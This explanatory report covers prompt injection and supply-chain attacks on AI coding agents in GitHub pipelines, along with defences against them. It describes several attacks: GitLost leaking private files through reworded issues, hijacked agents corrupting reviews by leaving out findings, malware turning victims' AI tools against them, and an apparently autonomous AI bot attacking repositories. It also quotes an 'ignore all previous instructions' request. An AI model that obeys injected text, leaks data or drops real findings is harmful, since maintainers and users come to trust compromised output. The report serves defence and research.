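OpenAI had a workflow that ran Codex twice in the same folder. An outsider could get the first pass to write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, which the second, more privileged pass would load as trusted guidance. Checking the first pass's answer would not have helped, because the instructions were in a file, not in the answer. OpenAI moved the two passes into isolated jobs. Underhill warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

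Meged advises teams to find everything the product labels as safe, read-only or pre-approved, and check whether a later component with more power relies on that label. Most of his findings fit this pattern. For instance, the command filter approved a piece of text that Git then ran as a program.

### A job that proposes and a job that acts

OpenAI's repair separates two runs of a model. A stricter design keeps the model out of the second job entirely:

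1. An agent with read-only access reads the outsider's text and writes a proposal in a fixed format, such as one label and a short comment.
2. GitHub passes the proposal to a second job on a new machine.
3. An ordinary script in that job checks each field and rejects anything unexpected.
4. The script makes the permitted changes, using a token that allows little else.

The reason for this design is that nobody can fully guarantee what a model will do after a prompt injection. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Arent Enough*, argued that developers can trust a model only as much as the least trusted text it reads. An agent that reads strangers' issues should therefore have no more authority than a stranger, however carefully its owner wrote the prompt.

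The script should take any value already available in the pipeline from there, not from the proposal. For example, it should take the issue number from the event that started the run, so that a prompt-injected agent can't change the labels on other issues. It should accept only labels from a fixed list, limit the length of comments, and remove links and images. It must also treat every field as data, because pasting a comment into a shell command would recreate the flaw in GitHub's old template.

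How much a proposal can leak depends on its format. A free-text comment could reveal a whole key at once. If the agent must instead choose exactly one of eight labels, each run can reveal at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. A key made of 40 random letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need at least 80 issues to extract it this way. A repository token would have expired long before then, but a model key might still be valid.

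This design is somewhat less flexible, because someone has to define every permitted action in advance. It also works only if nothing except the proposal passes between the jobs. At Cline, the triage job's token could not change the code, but the job could still influence the release through a shared cache.

GitHub Agentic Workflows follows this design. The agent, which runs on Claude or GitHub Copilot, has read-only permissions by default. To comment on an issue or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the request, and a separate job with the necessary permission carries it out. GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs". The workflow's author decides which kinds to allow and can limit their number.

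### GitLost

Levi showed in July 2026 that an agent with no power to change code could still cause a serious leak. Noma's demonstration used a GitHub Agentic Workflow that started when a person or an automatic rule assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, which presumably required a broader credential than the repository token.

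Levi's issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. It led the agent to fetch one file from a public repository and one from a private repository, then post the contents of both in a public comment. Both repositories belonged to Noma's test setup. A real attacker would have needed only to open an issue and wait for someone to assign it.

GitHub had guardrails to prevent this kind of leak. Levi tried different wordings until a small change led the model to recast its answer instead of refusing. This fits Brauchler's warning that attackers can get past any guardrail, though one demonstration doesn't show how often they would succeed.

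The attack required no stolen token or forbidden change, because posting comments was the agent's job. A script checking the comment would have found well-formed text of a reasonable length, and a password scanner would have found nothing in ordinary private documents. The reliable remedy is to restrict an agent that answers strangers in public to material that strangers may already read. An organisation that wants its agent to answer questions across repositories could run it separately for employees and post the answers privately.

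### The Agents Rule of Two

The problem in GitLost was the combination of permissions. Meta published the Agents Rule of Two in 2025 to catch such combinations. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the following in one session:

- input from people it has no reason to trust
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside

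If a task really needs all three, a person has to supervise it. The agent in GitLost had all three and no supervision.

| Job | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outward action | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue sorting | The issue | Only if the job holds secrets or can read private repositories | Labels and comments | Sensitive access |
| Review of an outsider's pull request | The code and its description | As for issue sorting, or if the project itself is private | Review comments | Sensitive access |
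| Release | None, if it uses only reviewed material | The right to publish | Publishing the package | Untrusted input |

Applied strictly, the rule would forbid most issue-sorting agents, because a model key is sensitive too. A credential proxy largely solves this by letting the agent use the key without reading it. Microsoft also lists file-reading tools among the things that make a workflow high-risk when it handles outsiders' text, because such a tool may find a credential that nobody knew was there.

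Release is the hardest of the three jobs to classify. Merged code still contains comments and documentation that outsiders wrote, although a maintainer has reviewed them. An agent that writes release notes from pull-request titles reads text that perhaps nobody has checked for instructions. If the agent runs in the publishing job, that job has all three elements. The agent could instead draft the notes in an earlier job, for a maintainer to edit before publication.

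A team also has to apply the rule to chains of jobs. In OpenAI's two-pass workflow, the second pass received an outsider's instructions through a shared folder, so checking only that pass's prompt would have missed them.

### How much each countermeasure helped in GitInject

GitInject measures several defences against the same attacks. Isbarov and colleagues used the nine of their eleven attacks that arrive through pull requests. Three used an instruction file to steal credentials, and three used one to corrupt a review. Two more used the pull request's description, one to steal credentials and the other to corrupt a review. The last ran up the model bill. The researchers also gave the agents five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

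| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 | Attacks that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | All |
| No stored checkout credentials | 6 | 5 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, model charges |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 | Four corrupted reviews, model charges |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 | Both attacks through the description, model charges |
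| Author filter | 0 | 4 | None of the nine |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | All, though the agent can't merge the change |
| First three defences together | 2 | 4 | Corrupted review through the description, model charges |
| First three defences and author filter | 0 | 3 | None of the nine |

Isbarov and colleagues recommend the first three defences together for projects that want fully automatic reviews of outsiders' code. Turning off the stored checkout credentials comes first because it made no ordinary tasks fail in these tests. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each made one ordinary task fail. Using both also made only one fail, which suggests that they interfered with the same task.

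The author filter stopped all nine attacks because it lets only trusted contributors start the agent, and every attack came from someone outside that group. This also means that outside contributors get no automatic review, and the filter does not stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer has already merged. The check can also fail. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found that Claude Code Action accepted any account that looked like a bot.

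Removing Markdown files only blocks instructions written in Markdown. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026) describes how a pull request could run code and steal secrets through a file that lists outside tool servers for the agent. The Gemini flaw that Novee reported also relied on a settings file. It is safer to load every such file from the project's own branch and give the agent the proposed change as text to examine.

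Only the author filter stopped the attack that runs up the owner's model bill. The model has to process the text before it can refuse the instruction, so the owner is charged either way. Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost of $0.32 for a run in which the model refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost the owner $32 if the model always refused and $111 if it always complied. A script could reject very long submissions before they reach the model, but it would also reject some large legitimate changes.

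These figures count attacks on particular workflows, and each test used the model on which the attack originally worked. With a model that refuses more injected instructions, fewer than nine attacks would succeed before any defence was added. The table therefore shows how much each defence helps when the model fails, not how likely the model is to fail.

### Why corrupted reviews are hard to prevent

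An agent hijacked by prompt injection has to find a credential, read it and send it somewhere in order to steal it, and a barrier at any of these stages can prevent the theft. But the agent can corrupt a review just by leaving out a finding, which doesn't require a secret, a shell or a new network connection.

The split design doesn't help much either when the agent leaves out a real finding. The checking script can reject a finding about a line that doesn't exist, but it can't detect a missing one. It has to accept an empty list, because an agent reviewing a good change would usually submit one too.

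Preventing the agent from merging has a similar limit. In GitInject, all four attacks on reviews still succeeded when the agent could only advise, because its review still omitted the flaw. A maintainer might then merge the change, believing that a security check had found nothing. The restriction does leave the final decision to a person, which is useful if that person reads the code.

Removing instruction files stopped three of these four attacks. The fourth, a fake notice about an internal audit in the pull request's description, worked against GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models but failed against the three Claude models and the newest GPT and Gemini models in the study.

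A team could have the agent review each change twice, with and without the contributor's explanation, and have a person look into any difference. Isbarov and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiments but did not test it as a defence. Reviewing twice would roughly double the cost of reviews and would miss an instruction in the code itself. For login code, cryptography and the workflow files, a person should review the change without relying on the agent's opinion. The agent's approval should also not count towards the approvals the project requires.

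### A configuration for a public repository

Suppose a public project wants an agent to sort new issues and review outsiders' pull requests. Neither job requires publishing anything or changing code. The team could build the following layers of protection, each addressing some of the risk left by the one before.

1. **Starting the agent.** Any new issue starts the sorting job. A review starts only when a maintainer requests one for a particular commit, and a script rejects very long submissions. The maintainer may still overlook an instruction in the change, and strangers can still reach the sorting agent.
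2. **Access.** The agent runs in its own workflow file, on a new machine. Its repository token can only read this repository, and checkout does not store it. The job can't request an identity token or write to a cache. An injected agent could still misuse the model key.
3. **Model key.** A proxy under a separate user account holds a key used only for this repository, with a daily spending limit. The agent's account has no `sudo` access. An attacker can still use up the day's budget, which stops the service until the next day.
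4. **Instructions.** The agent loads instruction and settings files only from the main branch, and receives the proposed change as text. The model may still obey something it reads in that text.
5. **Tools and network.** The agent can read and search the project folder but has no shell. A sandbox contains the whole agent, including its file-reading tool, and allows connections only to the proxy. The agent can't run tests, so it will miss some faults, and the sandbox may have an undiscovered gap.
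6. **Output.** The agent submits one label from a fixed list or a set of short findings. A second job without a model checks the format and posts the result, using a token that can't change code. The label may be wrong and the review misleading.
7. **Merging and release.** A maintainer reads the code before merging it, and the agent's review doesn't count as an approval. The release runs from another workflow file without caches or an agent, in a protected environment. A malicious change can still reach users if the maintainer overlooks it, and a reassuring review from the agent makes that more likely.

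## What the record of incidents shows

Public evidence about coding agents in pipelines ranges from confirmed harm to laboratory tests. Confirmed harm is the strongest evidence, and means that an attacker stole a credential, published an unauthorised release or otherwise got into someone else's systems. Next come attempted attacks in public repositories where nobody has shown any harm. In a demonstration, researchers attack a real project's workflow or a vendor's default configuration, usually in a private copy. In a laboratory test, they attack a workflow they configured themselves.

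The table classifies the attacks described so far. "Entry point" means the attacker got in by steering an agent, and "later tool" means the attacker got in another way and then used an agent.

| Case | Grade | Role of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Confirmed harm | Absent |
| `tj-actions/changed-files`, March 2025 | Confirmed harm | Absent |
| Cline, February 2026 | Confirmed harm | Probable entry point; the unauthorised release also installed an agent |
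| Axios, which reached OpenAI's signing workflow, March 2026 | Confirmed harm | Absent |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Confirmed harm | Absent |
| BO Team's attack on a Russian developer | Confirmed harm | Absent |
| Injections that Microsoft found | Attempt | Intended entry point |
| Khan's research on Angular | Demonstration | Absent |
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Demonstration | Entry point |
| RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action, January 2026 | Demonstration | Entry point |
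| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Demonstration | Entry point |
| Novee's attacks on three vendors' agents, August 2026 | Demonstration | Entry point |
| Depi's attack on the Codex repository, November 2026 | Demonstration of the early stages only | Entry point |
| Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action | Laboratory test | Entry point |
| GitInject | Laboratory test | Entry point |
| GitLost, July 2026 | Laboratory test | Entry point |

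The table leaves out the deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, which involved no attacker and happened outside pipelines. It also leaves out the survey by Wang and colleagues, which counted paths open to attack rather than actual attacks.

Agents were the entry point in almost every demonstration and test, but in only one of the six cases of confirmed harm. Researchers choose what to test, and many chose agents because they were new, so the upper rows are better evidence of what attackers have done.

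### Credential theft without agents

The compromise of `tj-actions/changed-files` shows how much damage attackers could do before agents were common in pipelines. Their code ran in projects that had changed nothing themselves. The usual figure of about 23,000 repositories counts all those that used the action, whether or not they were harmed. The security company Endor Labs found 218 repositories that had leaked secrets, mostly repository tokens that soon expired.

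In autumn 2026, several campaigns used stolen GitHub credentials on a larger scale. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one that the security company Wiz had tracked since September 15. An automated tool used each stolen token to add a workflow to every repository the token could reach. The workflow printed the repository's secrets in its log. The tool downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the run seconds later. Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts.

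According to IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026), the workflow encoded the secrets in a way that log masking did not recognise. Egress control would not have helped, because the secrets left through GitHub. Since July 28, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. This protection worked, and every public Gheist run that Wiz checked was still waiting for approval. The hold does not cover private repositories, where Wiz saw successful thefts.

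A larger campaign, wfx-loot, began on November 10. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that 4,837 compromised accounts opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test whether their tokens had write access. The attacker then pushed a script that collected secrets and cloud credentials, reversed the change within a minute, and deleted the run and its logs. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the script ran in at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those tested.

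A wfx-loot intrusion can continue after the owner replaces the stolen secrets. The script could change an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and could give workflows in the compromised repository a lasting way to sign in to Azure. The owner has to find and remove each of these changes separately.

These campaigns also exploit earlier thefts. Wiz traced some of Gheist's tokens to malware on developers' computers and to previous supply-chain attacks. Accounts hit by GhostAction, an October campaign, were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot. However, Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* treats a stolen account as the starting point, and Zorz reports that the company thinks different people ran the two campaigns.

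These attackers wanted the credentials that agents use, though none of them needed to steer an agent. A later version of Gheist searched self-hosted runners for AI providers' keys, and wfx-loot collected tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot.

### Malware that used its victims' AI tools

On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen npm publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects. No AI agent was involved in stealing the token, which the attackers got through a project workflow that ran under `pull_request_target` and pasted a pull request's title into a shell command.

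The malicious versions stayed on npm for about five hours. Their install script collected credentials in the usual way, and also checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q installed. If so, the script started the tool with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

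The AI tools probably added little to the theft. The script already contained the locations of the most common credentials, and some tools refused to help. But an agent that a developer has already installed and authorised can search a computer without the attacker writing a search program, and its activity may look normal to security software.

A month earlier, an attacker had submitted a pull request that extracted a GitHub token from the memory of Amazon's build service. The attacker used the token to alter Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor, adding code that instructed the Amazon Q agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension, which had nearly a million installations, as version 1.84.0. It later said that a syntax error had prevented the added code from running and that no customer had lost anything.

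The Amazon Q case counts as confirmed harm because the attacker stole a token and got an unauthorised change into a release. The attack could have done much more harm than it is known to have done. As with Nx, the attacker compromised the pipeline first and meant to use the agent afterwards.

The same method appeared in early 2026 in an altered extension for Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists it as a compromised version of the official extension. Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) reports that the extension started five AI coding assistants in a permissive mode to collect credentials from developers' machines.

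### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The Trivy extension was part of the aftermath of a campaign by an attacker that was apparently an AI agent. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, created on February 20, 2026, described itself as an autonomous security researcher running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* reports that the account claimed to have scanned about 47,391 repositories for weak workflows. Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which leaves open how much a person directed it.

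Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper examined the account's activity log in *When an AI agent came knocking*, written for Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the account's targets. Between February 27 and March 2, the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories.

Most of the attacks by the bot hackerbot-claw used flaws unrelated to AI. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes the bot's attack on awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, where a workflow ran outsiders' code with a token that could change the repository. The bot made six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed, but the last sent the token to an outside server. The bot also attacked a Microsoft repository by putting a command in a branch name, and a Datadog repository by putting one in a filename.

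Reports disagree about how many attacks worked. Sharma variously reports that the bot ran code in at least four of seven targets, ran code in at least six, and compromised five. Cohen confirms only three of six and lists Datadog's repository as uncertain. Datadog says that the bot's command did run there and that the bot pushed a branch with a harmless commit. The evidence is good for four targets: awesome-go, Datadog's scanner, Trivy and the cloud project Akri. Sharma's evidence for the Microsoft repository is mainly that one step took over two and a half minutes when it should have taken milliseconds.

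### Did the AI reviewers comply?

The bot also tried to steer Claude in two projects, and Claude refused all four times.

The bot opened two pull requests at ambient-code/platform, a project that uses Claude to review code automatically. Both replaced `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. The workflow ran under `pull_request_target`, let any GitHub user start the agent and held a token that could change code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected both attempts, warned the maintainers and advised them not to merge. The workflow's list of allowed tools would have blocked the file changes, but it allowed Claude to post comments, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

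At Datadog, the bot opened two issues aimed at a Claude agent that sorts issues. One asked the agent to label every open issue, and the other asked it to change the file that lists code owners. Claude ignored both requests and sorted the issues as usual. Hamsen and colleagues say that a successful injection could not have reached any sensitive secrets.

In the GitInject tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed both hostile instruction files. The newer model probably explains some of the difference, but hackerbot-claw's requests were also easier to spot. One of the Datadog issues openly told Claude to ignore all its previous instructions. Four refusals are too few to measure how reliably Claude resists such attacks. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.7% against Sonnet 4.5.

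Datadog's organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch and prevented workflows from approving one, so the bot could not alter the released code even after running a command. Datadog's account therefore contradicts Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that held.

### Who broke into Trivy?

Many reports blame hackerbot-claw for the campaign's worst damage, the takeover of Trivy's repository. An attacker stole a personal access token, made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded the altered extension. Sharma attributes all of this to the bot, whose code ran in a Trivy workflow on February 28.

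But BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* shows that another account had attacked the same repository about five hours before the bot's campaign began, planting code to extract secrets from the runner's memory. A Trivy maintainer initially thought the same person was behind both accounts. ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a site by McCarthy of Wiz, now labels as false the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. It quotes Aqua's finding that the bot behaved differently from the main attacker. The bot may still have obtained a token of its own, since a commit in its name appeared 19 minutes after its code ran.

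Whoever stole the token got in through an old weakness, a `pull_request_target` workflow that ran outsiders' code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company replaced its credentials around March 1 but missed some, much as Cline had missed its npm token. On March 19, the attacker used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub action. Pipelines that used those tags ran the malware before an apparently normal security scan.

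Aqua contained this attack in about three hours, but the attacker got back in three days later. Kudelski Security's *Investigating Two Variants of the Trivy Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) describes work for two affected clients, so the harm spread beyond Aqua. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* notes that the March attack came almost exactly a year after the one on `tj-actions/changed-files`. Both relied on version tags that an attacker could move.

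### The injection attempts that Microsoft observed

In Microsoft's examples from public repositories, attackers wrote directly to agents. The more advanced example was the apparent trial run in a fork of a documentation project, where an AI bot could search files, read them and open pull requests. The attacker's issue looked like a request for a diagnostic feature, but it gave the bot a precise series of steps rather than a general goal.

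The bot followed them, found the right page and added an invisible image tag that would have run a script in visitors' browsers to steal their login sessions. A maintainer or an automatic rule would still have had to merge the change.

Microsoft's examples are evidence that people are attempting such attacks and that at least one agent complied outside a research lab. They don't show how common the attempts are, because Microsoft gives no total.

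### What agents add for an attacker

When a pipeline runs an AI agent, an outsider may only need to write something that the agent will read. Without an agent, the outsider usually has to get code to run in the pipeline or steal an account that can change it. Gheist and wfx-loot relied on stolen accounts, while the TanStack and awesome-go attackers found workflows that ran strangers' code.

Some attacks before coding agents also needed only text. The branch names used against Ultralytics and the pull request title used against Nx worked because a workflow passed them to a shell. A maintainer can permanently fix that kind of flaw by passing the text as data, but an agent has to interpret the text to do its job.

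An agent can also cause harm without breaking any technical rule, as in GitLost and the corrupted reviews.

Prompt injection is less reliable for an attacker than shell injection, because a model may follow an instruction one day and refuse it the next, while a vulnerable shell runs an injected command every time. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, most of the attacks on ordinary workflow flaws got code to run and all the attacks on Claude failed, so the older flaws were more dependable for attackers at that time.

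### How reliable the record is

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. In his article, Sharma, a co-founder of StepSecurity, repeatedly advertises the company's product for blocking outbound connections and says StepSecurity could have prevented or detected every attack in the campaign. BoostSecurity promotes its own workflow scanner, and Datadog describes a detection system that runs on its own products. Logs and public pull requests support many of these companies' technical findings, but the companies still have a reason to publish quickly and emphasise the most alarming interpretation. News sites often repeat the first account. Companies that were attacked, on the other hand, have an incentive to describe the damage as limited.

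AI also makes a story more newsworthy. The claim that an AI bot had taken over Trivy spread widely and got much more attention than the correction.

The record also has gaps. Some flaws get no public advisory, and Guan complained that this happened with the Comment and Control flaws. Attackers remove evidence, and the only trace of a wfx-loot theft is often a missing number in the list of workflow runs. The stolen credential still works normally, so its owner may notice nothing until someone else uses it. Thefts from private repositories are even harder for outside researchers to see.

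These gaps mean that the number of known incidents is probably too low, for both agents and ordinary pipelines. The rate of agent incidents is also unknown, because nobody has a count of all agent runs. Even the large GH-AWTrace collection covers only one kind of agent workflow. Without that total, it is hard to judge how serious the known incidents are, since one confirmed theft would be much more alarming among a thousand runs than among a hundred million.

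### A new class of risk, or old mistakes?

Microsoft's researchers argue that agents create a new class of attack. They call the arrival of AI in GitHub Actions "a fundamental rewrite of the CI/CD security model", because ordinary language can now act as executable code. The demonstrations support them on this point, since an agent can follow a stranger's instructions even in a fully patched workflow with correct quoting.

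The confirmed harm better supports the view that agents expose old mistakes. Of the dozen or so harmful attacks described here, only the one on Cline probably began with an agent. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged Trivy's vulnerable workflow on November 29, 2025, three months before anyone exploited it. The security company ARMO notes that the Trivy attacks repeated an earlier pattern of movable tags, misused `pull_request_target` workflows and secrets taken from runner memory.

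One way to judge whether an incident depended on the agent is to imagine an ordinary script in its place. The attack on Trivy would have worked the same way. At Cline, a labelling script would not have let the outsider in, but the shared cache and the overly powerful nightly tokens would still have been exposed to anyone who found another way in. GitLost and the corrupted reviews in GitInject would have been impossible. Agents have therefore created some new kinds of harm, but the steps from a small intrusion to a stolen publishing token mostly predate them.

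The balance could change as more projects adopt agents. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows using Claude Code Action, and GitInject reported about three times as many in September 2026. The two searches may have used different counting methods, so the growth is uncertain. But each new workflow gives strangers another agent they can send text to, often in a project with older, unfixed flaws.
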